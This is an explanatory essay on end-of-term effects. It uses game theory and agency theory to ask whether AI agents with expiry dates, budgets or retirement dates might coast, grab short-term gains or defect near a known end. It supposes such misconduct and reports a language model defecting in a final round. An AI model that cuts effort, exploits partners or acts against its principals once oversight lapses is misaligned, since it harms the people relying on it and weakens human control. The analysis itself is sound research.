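# End-of-term effects: how agents behave when they know their last day, and what this implies for AI agents with expiry dates

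## What an end-of-term effect is and which endings AI agents face

An end-of-term effect is a change in an agent's behaviour that comes from knowing that its term ends at or near a given time. An everyday example is a sales representative who has resigned and leaves on Friday. Until now, the representative has returned customers' calls promptly and kept discounts within the company's guidelines, partly out of professional pride and partly because a manager could withhold a bonus or promotion for doing otherwise. After Friday, the manager will have no promotion to withhold. The representative might put in little effort during the last week, take something for personal gain before leaving, or write careful notes for a successor.

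Economists call the company in this story the principal because it delegates a task, and the representative the agent because they carry it out with some discretion. Their goals rarely match exactly. Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that this divergence produces "agency costs", which include the damage it does and what the principal spends on rules and supervision to limit it. A principal could avoid much of the damage by giving the agent no discretion, but delegating would then lose most of its purpose.

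Kolt argues that AI agents raise the same problem. An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts towards a goal with limited human supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a company's files. In one of Kolt's examples, a user instructs an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting from $100,000. The agent has to decide for itself which platform to use, which customers to target and how to market to them.

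An agent's horizon is how far ahead it considers results when choosing what to do now. In the spring, the representative's horizon with this employer was several years, and now it is five days. It may still be longer with other employers, who can ask for a reference. A known end is an end date or last round that the agent has been told about or can work out in advance. End-of-term effects arise when a known end shortens the horizon.

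The question has become practical for AI agents because people who work on security now want to give them end dates. The August 2026 Cyber Daily op-ed *Australian AI agents need expiration dates, not just permissions* proposes an "authority lease" for every AI agent in production use. The lease names a human owner, a narrow business purpose, the systems and actions the agent may use, an expiry or review date, and the evidence required for renewal. On that date, the agent's authority lapses unless the owner actively renews it. The proposal is meant to prevent drift, in which a pilot project works for several weeks, people stop noticing it, and it begins to affect more consequential work without anyone having decided that it should. The op-ed suggests a trial of 30-day leases for three agents, with the owner answering four questions about each agent five days before renewal. These measures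 address human inattention, and the op-ed does not discuss whether an agent with a 30-day lease would itself act differently on day 29.

### Five behaviours

At least four kinds of bad conduct go under the heading of end-of-term effects, along with one good kind that people tend to forget. The departing representative could show any of them:

- Working less: the representative stops looking for new customers and lets calls go to voicemail.
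- Taking gains now at a later cost: on Thursday the representative closes a large sale at a discount that will lose the company money next year, because the commission arrives this month.
- Breaking faith with partners: the representative and a colleague have passed each other leads for years, and in the last week the representative takes one and gives none back.
- Acting on one's own preferences once nobody can punish it: the representative steers a contract to a supplier run by a friend, or finally tells a rude customer what the whole office thinks. There may be no money in it.
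- Finishing well and handing over: the representative clears the backlog, writes up each account and introduces the successor to the customers.

These are easy to confuse, which causes problems when somebody tries to measure them. If the representative makes half as many sales calls in the final week, they could be coasting or spending the time on good handover notes. The call log would look the same in both cases.

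They also depend on different conditions. Working less only appeals to an agent that would rather avoid effort. Taking gains early requires a benefit that arrives before the end and a downside that arrives after it. Breaking faith requires a partner and a relationship that was held together by the expectation of future dealings. Economists call such arrangements relational contracts. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes them as webs of informal agreements and norms that create incentives through the value of the future relationship. Acting on one's own preferences requires preferences that differ from the principal's. So an agent can easily show one of these behaviours without the others. An AI agent running an online shop could work as thoroughly as ever on its last day and still sell the stock below cost to hit a revenue target.

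### What the standard argument needs

The usual argument for expecting bad behaviour near the end is a comparison of costs and benefits. Say the representative could gain *g* by breaking a rule. Let *p* be the chance that the employer finds out while it can still respond, *L* what the representative would then lose, and *m* how much the representative minds breaking the rule, discovered or not. Keeping the rule is the better choice when

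*pL* + *m* ≥ *g*.

With invented numbers, let the gain be $500, the chance of discovery one in five, and the loss $10,000 in future pay. The expected loss is $2,000, so the rule holds even for someone with no scruples. In the last week only a final bonus of $1,000 remains at stake and the expected loss drops to $200. Now the rule holds only if the representative's scruples are worth at least $300. (In practice *p* probably falls too, since many things done on Thursday come to light the following month.)

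The argument depends on three conditions.

An end-of-term effect requires the agent to know when its term will end. If the company dismisses the representative without warning on Friday at noon, the representative had no reason to behave differently that week. When the end is certain and everyone involved knows it, the effect may start well before the final day through backward induction, in which each party works out what will happen in the last round and then reasons back to the first.

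The agent must also have discretion that the principal can't easily observe. A manager who approves every discount before it reaches the customer can refuse a bad one on the agent's last day as easily as on any other. Kolt writes that it may be difficult to determine, even afterwards, whether an AI agent has reached its goals effectively and ethically, and more so as the goals become more complex and harder to measure.

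Finally, the agent must have been behaving well at least partly because of later consequences. If *m* alone exceeds *g*, the end date changes nothing. It also changes nothing for an agent that always ignored later consequences, since that agent was already breaking the rule whenever it gained by doing so. For people, much of *L* is career concerns, the incentive to work well now because it improves future pay, office or reputation. Some of that incentive outlasts any particular job.

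The last of these conditions makes the answer for AI agents unclear. Hadfield and Koh point out that most humans dislike work, whereas designers can, at least in principle, choose an AI agent's rewards so that it has no reason to shirk. An AI agent also has no salary or pension to lose. But Hadfield and Koh also note that language models learn from economics textbooks and accounts of human behaviour, which presumably include many people in their last week at work, and that nobody can be sure what a trained model is optimising. An agent with no stake in its own future might still act like a departing employee because it learned from descriptions of how they usually behave.

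### The endings an AI agent can meet

"The end" covers several different events in the life of an AI agent, and none of them is much like a person's retirement.

One ending comes during training, before anyone puts the agent to work. Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. What would have happened after the episode normally doesn't affect the score, so an agent scored on a simulated shop's cash at the end of the month gets no credit for customers who would have returned the next month. The end of an episode is like an employee's last day at work in this respect, but it differs in two ways. Retirement takes consequences away, whereas the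 end of an episode is often when the agent is scored, and the model then starts again, perhaps many thousands of times.

A second ending comes when an agent fills its context window, the limited amount of text that a language model can take into account at once, including its own reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the limit as one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the company's recent Claude models and 200,000 for the others. On a long job, the instructions, documents, tool results and the model's own output all take up space in the window, and if the model reaches the limit while writing, its output stops there. Operators can usually avoid this with compaction, in which the server replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. The agent can then continue the job, but it loses some of the detail.

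Anthropic supplies a running count of the space left in the context window to only two Claude models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. This makes them time-aware agents, meaning AI agents that receive the remaining time or budget as part of their input. Other Claude models have no count of how much space is left unless an operator supplies it.

Some budgets, by contrast, are designed to let the agent see the end coming. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that gives the model a token allowance for a whole job, covering its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final text. In the worked example, an agent checking a code repository for security problems starts with 100,000 tokens and finishes with about 81,000 left. The model receives a countdown throughout the job so that it can pace itself and "finish gracefully", by summarising its findings and reporting progress instead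 of stopping mid-action. The designers are relying on the benign kind of end-of-term effect.

This end is soft, though. The model may exceed the allowance when stopping would do more harm than finishing, the operator can increase it partway through, and the user's next message starts a new one. Other budgets are stricter. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes an enforced cap on what one session of a Claude agent may spend. Reaching the cap pauses the session, and the operator can then raise or remove the cap. *Budget*, from the software company Docker, describes limits on money, tokens or working time, and a run stops when it crosses any of them. A contractor whose client has run out of money but may soon find more is a closer human comparison than retirement.

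Even when developers retire a model, the event only weakly resembles a person's retirement. At Anthropic, The Decoder reported, retirement normally means that the public can no longer use the model but the company keeps its weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interviewing models when it deprecates them. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Paying subscribers could still use it after that date. Anthropic publishes tentative retirement dates in advance, but the entry for Claude Opus 4.6, "Not sooner than February 5, 2027", gives only the earliest possible date. Most individual jobs will end long before the model that performs them retires,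 so the retirement date will probably not affect any one of them much.

The last ending is the lapsed mandate, which an authority lease would create. An expiry date is the fixed time at which an AI agent's authority to act, or its operation, ends. This ending is the one most like a human term of office or a fixed-term contract, and several organisations already recommend or sell some version of it. In Singapore, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, government guidance for organisations that use agents, advises that authorisations generally be limited to a period or a session. Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, offers policies that set when an agent's access to resources expires (Microsoft, 2026).

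*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a more thorough design in which every permission expires. When one agent delegates to another, the second agent's permission cannot outlast the first's, and the system deletes expired permissions. Long-running work continues through periodic, recorded renewals. Permissions expire for security reasons, so that an attacker who takes over an agent can misuse its authority only for a limited time.

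An AI agent's permission can expire partway through the task it was granted for or remain valid after the task ends. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that was valid when granted but has since become stale, excessive or ambiguous. Frequent renewal does not fully solve the problem, because people tire of approving requests and start granting broad permissions to make them stop.

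When an agent's mandate lapses, the model itself may well keep running, perhaps under many other mandates at once, whereas a retiring employee usually had only one job. If owners renew mandates almost automatically, the expiry date works more like an annual review than a last day, because an agent that can expect renewal still has a future that its conduct can affect. *ERC-8370*, a draft standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, sets a firmer limit. Whoever creates the agent fixes the length and number of its periods, and therefore its absolute end, and nobody can change these values later. At each renewal, the agent's guardian can only accept or refuse the next period. An agent given twelve periods of 30 days could work out on its first day that its authority cannot last beyond day 360.

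## Game theory: why a known last round can undo cooperation

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One of its arguments is that an agent whose authority cannot last beyond day 360 can start breaking faith with its partners on day 1, not only in the last few days. The argument is usually made using a simple game called the prisoner's dilemma.

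### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the two sales representatives who pass each other leads each meet one customer a week who would suit the other better. Passing the lead on is cooperating, and keeping it is defecting. The points below stand for whatever they both want more of, in this case commission.

| | Colleague cooperates | Colleague defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Representative cooperates** | 3 points each | 0 for the representative, 5 for the colleague |
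| **Representative defects** | 5 for the representative, 0 for the colleague | 1 point each |

If they work together for only one week, the representative does better by defecting whatever the colleague does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the colleague cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the colleague defects. The same is true for the colleague, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

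Now let them work together for ten weeks. If both cooperate throughout, each ends up with 30 points, and if both defect throughout, each ends up with 10. Repetition also lets them punish each other. Suppose the colleague cooperates until the representative first defects, and then defects for good. A representative who defects from week 1 onward gets 5 points that week and 1 point in each of the other nine, for a total of 14 instead of 30.

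Week 10 is different because the colleague has no week left in which to retaliate. A representative who cooperates for nine weeks and then defects earns 32 points (nine weeks at 3 and one at 5), while the colleague earns 27.

### Working back from the last week

Backward induction starts from week 10. No later cooperation is at stake that week, so both players defect, as they would in the one-week game, whatever happened earlier. If they cooperate in the other nine weeks, each can expect at most 28 points, 27 from those weeks and 1 from week 10.

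In week 9, the representative knows that the colleague will defect in week 10 anyway, so the choice in week 9 cannot affect later points. If the representative defects in week 9 while the colleague still cooperates, the representative gets 24 points from the first eight weeks, 5 in week 9 and 1 in week 10, which is 30 instead of 28. The colleague can make the same calculation, so both defect in week 9 and each gets 26.

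In week 8, both players know that they will both defect in weeks 9 and 10. A player who defects alone in week 8 finishes with 28 points instead of 26, but if both defect, each finishes with 24. The same incentive applies in every earlier week. Defecting alone gains a player 2 points, but once both defect, each is 2 points worse off. Defection therefore spreads from the last round back to week 1, which leaves each player with 10 points. This process is called unravelling.

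Game theorists call a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own. A subgame-perfect equilibrium remains a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, even points the players don't expect to reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, defecting in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium when the number of rounds is fixed and known, however large it is. The same entry traces the reasoning to David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer who gets help today has no selfish reason to return it tomorrow. The other farmer foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests.

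Adding more players doesn't necessarily sustain cooperation. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that when members of a group keep changing partners and know which round is last, universal defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if everyone can see all past actions.

The players may not need to know exactly when the game will end. The philosopher Gregory Kavka observed in 1983 that an upper limit on the number of rounds is enough if everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. The players would defect in the last possible round if they reached it, so they would also defect in the round before, and so on. This matters for the Ethereum draft standard described earlier, because an agent given twelve periods may not know how many it will get, but knows it will get no more than twelve.

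Taken literally, though, Kavka's argument would rule out almost all cooperation between people. The Stanford entry gives the example of a shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and will live less than a thousand years. The shopkeeper and a customer therefore know they will do business at most a trillion times. It seems absurd that knowing this limit should stop them from trusting each other today.

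### What each step assumes

The absurdity comes from the beliefs the argument requires. In week 10, the representative needs no view about the colleague, because defecting is better whatever the colleague does. In week 9, the representative has to believe that the colleague will defect in week 10. In week 8, the representative has to believe that the colleague will defect in week 9, which requires believing that the colleague expects the representative to defect in week 10. By week 1 there are nine of these beliefs, one inside another. Game theorists usually assume all of them at once by making the players' rationality common knowledge, which means that each player is rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

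The players also have to keep these beliefs when the evidence goes against them. Suppose the pair have somehow cooperated for eight weeks. By the induction, the representative should still expect defection in week 9 because the colleague is rational, but by the same argument, a rational colleague would already have defected eight times. Some philosophers conclude that the assumptions undermine themselves. If a player's early cooperation made the other doubt that player's rationality, and that doubt led to weeks of mutual cooperation, then the "irrational" opening would have been the better choice.

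### When nobody knows which week is the last

If every week might be followed by another, there is no known last week from which to start the induction. Let *p* be the continuation probability, the constant chance after each week that another will follow. As before, the colleague cooperates until the first defection and defects in every week after it.

A representative who always cooperates gets 3 points this week, 3 more with probability *p*, 3 more with probability *p*², and so on:

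3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3 / (1 − *p*).

A representative who defects now gets 5 points this week and then 1 point for each week that follows:

5 + *p* + *p*² + … = 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *p*) gives

3 ≥ 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, and therefore *p* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The chance of another week is the same every week, so a representative who has no reason to defect now will have no reason later either. Defecting gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later week, so it brings no net gain if the pair can expect at least one more week on average. The threshold is *p* = 0.5 because the pair can then expect exactly one more week.

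If the game has a 0.9 probability of continuing after each week, its expected length is ten weeks. Steady cooperation is then worth 30 points on average and defecting at once is worth 14, the same as in the fixed ten-week game. However, players can no longer plan to collect 32 by defecting in the last week, because they don't know which week that will be. Two partnerships of the same average length can therefore have very different prospects if only one has a known end date.

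Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect every week, neither can do better by cooperating alone, so constant defection is still an equilibrium.

Cooperation can also unravel when there is no known last round. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example in which the chance of another round starts close to 1 and falls towards one half without reaching it. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 5. By the same calculation as above, cooperation requires a chance of continuing of at least 0.6. At some point the chance falls below 0.6 for good. The players can foresee this, so backward induction from that point rules out cooperation from the first round. If a lone defector gets 4 instead, the threshold is 0.5, the chance never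 falls that low, and cooperation can survive. Cooperation could therefore unravel for an agent that has no expiry date but whose renewal becomes less and less likely.

### Selten's chain store

The economist Reinhard Selten thought backward induction was flawed as a guide to behaviour, and made up a story to show why in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) sets out the details. A chain has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop, and everyone sees what happens in each town before the next decision. If a competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the competitor earns 1 by using the money elsewhere. If the competitor opens a shop and the chain puts up with it, both earn 2. If the chain starts a price war, both earn nothing.

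In town 20, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it will accept the newcomer and earn 2 instead of the 0 it would get from a price war. The competitor knows this and opens a shop. A price war in town 19 would therefore not change what happens in town 20, so the chain accepts the newcomer in town 19 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so all 20 competitors open shops and the chain earns 40.

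Most people who hear the story think the chain should fight early on. In Trockel's illustration, it fights the first seven newcomers and earns nothing from them. If the next nine competitors then stay out, the chain has earned 45, which beats the "rational" total with four towns to go. The eighth competitor must decide whether to trust the theory's prediction of a peaceful response after seven others relied on it and lost money.

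Selten argued that well-informed players could not be expected to act on the induction, but did not claim that it contained a mistake. Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement" between theory and plausible behaviour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one can explain the disagreement by supposing that players come to value cooperation for its own sake as they play. Selten found that kind of explanation less satisfactory for a chain starting price wars, and instead proposed a theory of limited rationality. In this theory, people make decisions at three levels, so someone can understand the induction and still not act on it.

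Others looked for an answer that kept the players rational. Robert Rosenthal argued in 1981 that each player should assign probabilities to what the others will do later, as in any other decision under uncertainty, instead of assuming that they will all play the equilibrium. The eighth competitor could then learn from what happened in the first seven towns. This is sensible, but it leaves open where the probabilities come from and whether a small doubt would be enough to matter.

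### A small chance of a committed partner

It can be enough, as Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved. They kept the fixed and known number of rounds and changed one belief. In terms of the sales representatives, the colleague thinks there is a small chance that the representative is committed to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever the colleague did in the round before. (This is a conditional kind of cooperator. A colleague could exploit someone who cooperated no matter what.)

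Suppose the representative is an ordinary self-interested player. Defecting while the colleague is cooperating would reveal this, because the committed type would never do that. The induction would then apply, and both would defect to the end. So the representative protects their reputation by imitating the committed type for most of the game.

The colleague also has a reason to cooperate. If the representative turns out to be self-interested, the colleague loses a little in one round and then defects. If the representative is committed, the colleague gains 2 points over mutual defection in every remaining round, so the possible gain grows with the length of the game while the possible loss stays fixed. With a 10% chance of commitment and *n* rounds to go, the result of Kreps and colleagues implies that the colleague can expect at least 0.2*n* − 1 points more than from steady defection.

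Near the end, too few rounds remain for this to work. Suppose two rounds remain and the colleague expects the representative to cooperate in the first. If the colleague defects now, they earn 5 + 1 = 6 points over the two rounds. If the colleague cooperates now and defects in the last round, they earn 3 points now, then 5 if the representative is committed or 1 if the representative is self-interested. Cooperating now is worth it only if the representative is at least 50% likely to be committed.

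Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt, but not on the length of the game. For the payoffs used here and a 10% doubt, a self-interested representative will certainly keep up the imitation while more than 62 rounds remain. That guarantees much cooperation in a thousand-round game but none in a ten-round game. They note that the limit is loose, so actual equilibria may involve much more cooperation.

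Cooperation can last even when the colleague knows that the representative is self-interested, as long as the representative is unsure whether the colleague knows. The colleague can play along because both of them benefit from the pretence. Kreps and colleagues show that further layers of doubt can be added, and that cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as the representative's self-interest is not common knowledge.

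Doubt about a player's motives doesn't always make cooperation possible. Suppose one player might enjoy cooperating when the other does too, but the other is known to be selfish. The selfish player will defect in the last round, so the first will have no cooperation to enjoy, and cooperation unravels as before. If each player thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, cooperation becomes possible, but only if both also expect it.

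The same idea resolves the chain-store paradox. Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, let the competitors suspect that the chain might be one that profits from price wars or always starts them. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early newcomers. The competitors foresee this, and all but those in the last few towns stay out. Trockel accepted that such doubts are realistic but wanted an answer that worked without them.

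### Games with more than one equilibrium

Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma unravels partly because the last round has only one equilibrium. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, studied games in which each round has several equilibria, some better for a player than others. Players can agree to play a good equilibrium in the last round if everyone has cooperated and a bad one if anyone has not. Because both are equilibria, the threat is believable even with no later round to enforce it.

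For example, suppose the sales representatives each have a third option, to fall out publicly. If either does so, the office shuts down their joint accounts and both lose 2 points that week. Once one has fallen out, the other's choice doesn't change the result, so a mutual falling-out is an equilibrium. Mutual defection, at 1 point each, is still an equilibrium.

Now suppose that they plan to cooperate for nine weeks, then defect in week 10 if both have cooperated throughout and fall out if either has not. Defecting in week 9 would gain the defector 2 points but lower their week 10 result from 1 to −2, leaving them 1 point worse off overall. Defecting earlier is no better because they can fall out in every week that follows. They therefore keep to the plan and finish with 28 points each, even though both knew the end date from the start.

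Benoît and Krishna proved a general version. If each player gets different payoffs in at least two equilibria of the single round, then (under fairly weak further conditions) a long enough game can bring the players' average payoffs close to almost any possible result that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. In their 1996 paper, they argue that the important question is therefore whether the closing phase contains a big enough threat, rather than whether the game is finite or infinite.

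This probably describes many real endings better than the prisoner's dilemma does. Colleagues can part on good or bad terms, and the difference often matters to both. The equivalent for two software agents that will not deal with each other again is less clear.

### Deadlines that only one side knows

The third result keeps the prisoner's dilemma and fully rational players, but changes who knows the end date. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) considers two partners who each know when they will leave but not when the other will. The partnership ends when the first one leaves. Each partner therefore knows a date by which it must be over, and one might expect each to start the induction from that date.

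Each does defect on their own last day, but a representative who leaves on Friday may have a reason to cooperate on Thursday. The colleague probably has a later last day, and so expects to cooperate on Friday as usual if nothing goes wrong on Thursday. By cooperating on Thursday, the representative keeps the colleague's trust and can take advantage of it on Friday. With the payoffs used here, and ignoring the chance that the colleague's last day is Thursday, cooperating on Thursday loses the representative 2 points but raises Friday's result from 1 to 5 if the colleague is staying past Friday. Cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of the colleague staying is at least one half. The motive is selfish, but it stops defection from spreading back to Thursday.

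In Salmi's model, each partner knows only their own end date, and the two dates are independent. The partners need the same continuation probability to sustain cooperation as they would if neither knew their own date. Knowing their own dates doesn't reduce cooperation in the earlier rounds, but they would not cooperate at all if both dates were public.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when the partners' end dates are related. If a shared project is ending and both partners will probably leave on Friday, the colleague will probably defect that day regardless, so there is no point in cooperating on Thursday. Salmi proves that cooperation can still survive if the partnership is likely to be long, however likely a shared date is, as long as it isn't certain. As the end approaches, each partner begins to defect with some probability. A partner who keeps cooperating is therefore more likely to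 have a later date, which keeps trust just high enough for cooperation to continue.

In another version, only one partner is leaving, and the other may or may not have heard. A partner who has heard sometimes carries on as normal to appear unaware. Salmi concludes that employers may harm teamwork less by telling people privately about a coming change than by announcing it to everyone.

An even smaller gap in knowledge can make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that players can cooperate when the game's length is not common knowledge, even if they all know it to within one round and nearly always know it exactly. An expiry date in a public record that every party has read leaves no such gap.

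### The last round itself

None of these three results removes the incentive to defect at the end. The self-interested player with a reputation eventually has no rounds left in which to use it. In Benoit and Krishna's games, the players must play a single-round equilibrium in the last round, so the sales representatives who can fall out still defect in week 10. Salmi's partners defect on their last day even though their dates are private.

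The two parts of the argument have very different requirements. A player who knows the round is the last and wants more points will defect, whatever they believe about the other player. Unravelling also requires the players to share a series of beliefs about each other's rationality, and a small doubt can be enough to preserve cooperation for most of the game. A known end is therefore a fairly good reason to expect trouble from a self-interested agent on its final day, but a much weaker reason to expect it months earlier.

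Preventing defection in the last round requires changing what a player gains from it. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that players voluntarily pay deposits to a neutral intermediary as the game goes on. The intermediary returns each player's deposit at the end unless that player defected. The paper shows that the deposit must be at least as large as the gain from defecting in the last round, which here is 5 − 3 = 2 points, and that this minimum doesn't depend on the length of the game. Cooperation then holds in every round, including the last. The arrangement requires an intermediary who can observe what the players did and will follow the rules, and players who care about getting their deposits back.

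Scruples would have the same effect. Nothing remains to be lost after the last round, so *m* in the earlier formula has to be worth at least the 2 points gained by defecting. Indifference to small sums would also work. A representative who regards 30 points and 32 as practically the same has no reason to defect even in week 10. Economists have built a line of models on players who are satisfied with coming close to the best result.

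A player might also be unable to treat the last round differently. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) analyses players who must follow one rule with the same probability in every round, so becoming more likely to defect in week 10 also makes them more likely to defect in week 1. For such players, with the payoffs used here, full cooperation is stable in any game of three or more rounds, even when everyone knows the length. An AI agent fits this description only if it does not react to the round number.

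Real players fall between these models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that human cooperation declines gradually, typically to 10 to 20 per cent in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the language models it covers, cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten.

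## Agency theory: how incentives weaken as a job or term of office ends

The two sales representatives were equals, and each could punish the other by defecting. Most working relationships are less equal, with a principal who delegates work to an agent. Agency theory, the branch of economics that studies these relationships, explains trouble near the end more simply than backward induction does. The agent's incentive to work well shrinks because fewer years remain in which good work can be rewarded.

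### Career concerns

In *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, Fama (1980) tried to explain how large companies survive when their managers don't own them. Shareholders spread their money over many firms, so few have much reason to watch any one manager. Fama argued that much of the discipline comes from the job market, because a manager's results are evidence of talent and affect what this firm or any other will offer the manager next year.

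In a simple version of the model, a manager's output in any year is

output = ability + effort + luck.

Employers see the output but not its three parts. Ability drifts over time, so they have to keep estimating it. Each year they offer a wage equal to the output they expect. If the manager does better than expected, they put a fraction *s* of the surprise down to ability and the rest down to luck, and next year's wage rises by *s* for each extra unit of output. One good year counts for less as later results come in, so it adds *s*(1 − *s*) to the wage after that, then *s*(1 − *s*)², and so on. For a manager with *n* years of work left after this one, the gains add up to

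1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

Over a long career this comes close to 1. Ignoring interest, an extra dollar of output eventually brings the manager an extra dollar in wages, and a dollar's worth of shirking eventually costs a dollar. Fama calls this full "ex post settling up". If *s* is 0.3, the gains are:

| Years of work left after this one | Later wages gained per extra $1 of output |
|---|---|
| 10 | $0.97 |
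| 5 | $0.83 |
| 3 | $0.66 |
| 2 | $0.51 |
| 1 | $0.30 |
| 0 | $0.00 |

The incentive fades slowly at first and then quickly. It fades sooner in jobs where luck affects results more, because employers then infer less from any one year's results. With *s* at 0.1, a manager with five years left gets back only 41 cents on the dollar.

The incentive from career concerns depends on how many years of working life remain, whichever firm employs the worker. A 40-year-old finishing a three-year contract still has nearly the full incentive, while a 64-year-old finishing the same contract may have almost none. Career concerns therefore give much more reason to expect slack at the end of a career than at the end of a job.

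Employers can foresee the slack and offer less for the final year, so the manager pays for it in advance and, on average, neither side takes an unexpected loss. But once the wage is fixed, the manager still gains by slacking. Fama points out that such managers may shirk more than they would like to, given that they are paying for it through lower wages.

Bengt Holmström developed the idea more formally in *Managerial Incentive Problems: A Dynamic Perspective* (1999). *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in that paper and found that the results stay qualitatively the same. In Holmström's basic case, the manager's ability never changes, so employers learn less about it from each new result. In a five-year career where employers start out as unsure about the manager's ability as they are about one year's luck, an extra dollar of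 output in the first year raises the next four years' wages by a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a dollar, a total of $1.28. An extra dollar of output raises later wages by a total of $0.78 if it comes in the second year, $0.45 in the third, $0.20 in the fourth and nothing in the fifth.

A first-year manager can therefore have reason to put in more effort than the resulting output justifies. Fama had noticed the same thing among young economists, who may gain more from a good article, through their reputations, than its publisher does.

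The approaching end causes only part of the later decline in effort. Even with no end in sight, a manager of fixed ability would work less hard as employers became more certain of that ability. Researchers who find that effort falls over a career have to separate this learning effect from an end-of-term effect.

### A project that outlasts the manager

Career concerns explain why someone might work less. A short horizon can also distort the decisions of a manager who works as hard as ever.

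Suppose a project costs $10 million now and returns $4 million a year for five years, starting this year. It brings in $20 million in all, so (ignoring interest) the company should go ahead. The manager who decides gets a bonus of 5% of each year's profit.

With three years left in the job, the manager will be there for $12 million of the project's returns. The project adds $2 million to the profits that determine the bonus, which raises the bonus by $100,000. With two years left, the manager will be there for only $8 million of the returns, and the project would reduce the bonus by $100,000. The manager's decision changes when 2.5 years remain (the $10 million cost divided by returns of $4 million a year), even though the project is just as good as before.

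A bigger bonus makes this worse. At 10% of profit, the manager with two years left would lose $200,000 by approving the project. Managers about to leave can also gain from projects that pay off early but lose money overall. A deal that brings in $10 million now and costs $4 million a year for five years would lose the company $10 million, but a manager in the final year, on the original 5%, would collect an extra $300,000 for signing it.

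A stake in results after the manager leaves would help, as would a current measure that reflects those later results. A share price can be such a measure if investors understand what the project is worth. Research spending has roughly the same pattern of early costs and late returns, and studies disagree on whether departing chief executives cut it.

### Re-election as the reward

Voters also delegate work that they can't easily observe. Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, assumed that office-holders pursue their own interests and that voters can remove them. Barro concluded that elections only partly control politicians, and that their effect depends on factors such as salary and how often elections take place. Office has to be worth keeping, an idea that Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, describes as giving the politician just enough benefit from office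 for the threat of removal to work.

Lai (2025), in *Political Economy of Development*, boils the argument down to two periods. A governor's results are again the sum of competence, effort and luck, and effort *e* costs the governor *e*²/2. A term in office is worth *R*. Better results raise the chance of re-election, by *p*′ for each extra unit. The governor adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains, which happens at

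*e* = *p*′ × *R*.

If a second term is worth 10 and each unit of results adds five percentage points to the chance of winning it, the governor chooses an effort of 0.5. If the law forbids a second term, results can't earn one, so the governor chooses zero effort. Political scientists call an office-holder who cannot or will not serve another term a lame duck.

The zero arises because Lai's model leaves out a governor's scruples, hopes of higher office and obligations to a party. Real governors usually have some of these, so the evidence on governors who cannot run again is less clear-cut.

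In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, Ferejohn (1986) analysed how high a standard voters should set if they re-elect any governor whose results meet it. The governor knows how difficult conditions are before deciding how hard to work, but the voters may not. Suppose re-election is worth 6 units of effort to the governor, and achieving results of 10 takes 4 units in good times and 7 in bad times. If voters demand 10, the governor does nothing in bad times and loses office, so voters get 5 on average when good and bad times are equally likely. If they demand 8, the governor needs only 5.6 units of effort in bad times, so voters always get 8. In the last term allowed by a binding term limit, the governor cannot be re-elected, so no standard has any effect.

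Backward induction can also remove first-term incentives. Suppose governors are limited to two terms and voters care only about effort. A governor will make no effort in a second term, whereas a newcomer who can still be re-elected might. Voters therefore have no reason to re-elect anyone, and a governor who foresees this has no reason to work in the first term either. Lai's version avoids this problem because results also depend on competence. Good first-term results suggest that a governor is competent and will remain so in the second term, which gives voters a reason to re-elect them even if they stop making an effort.

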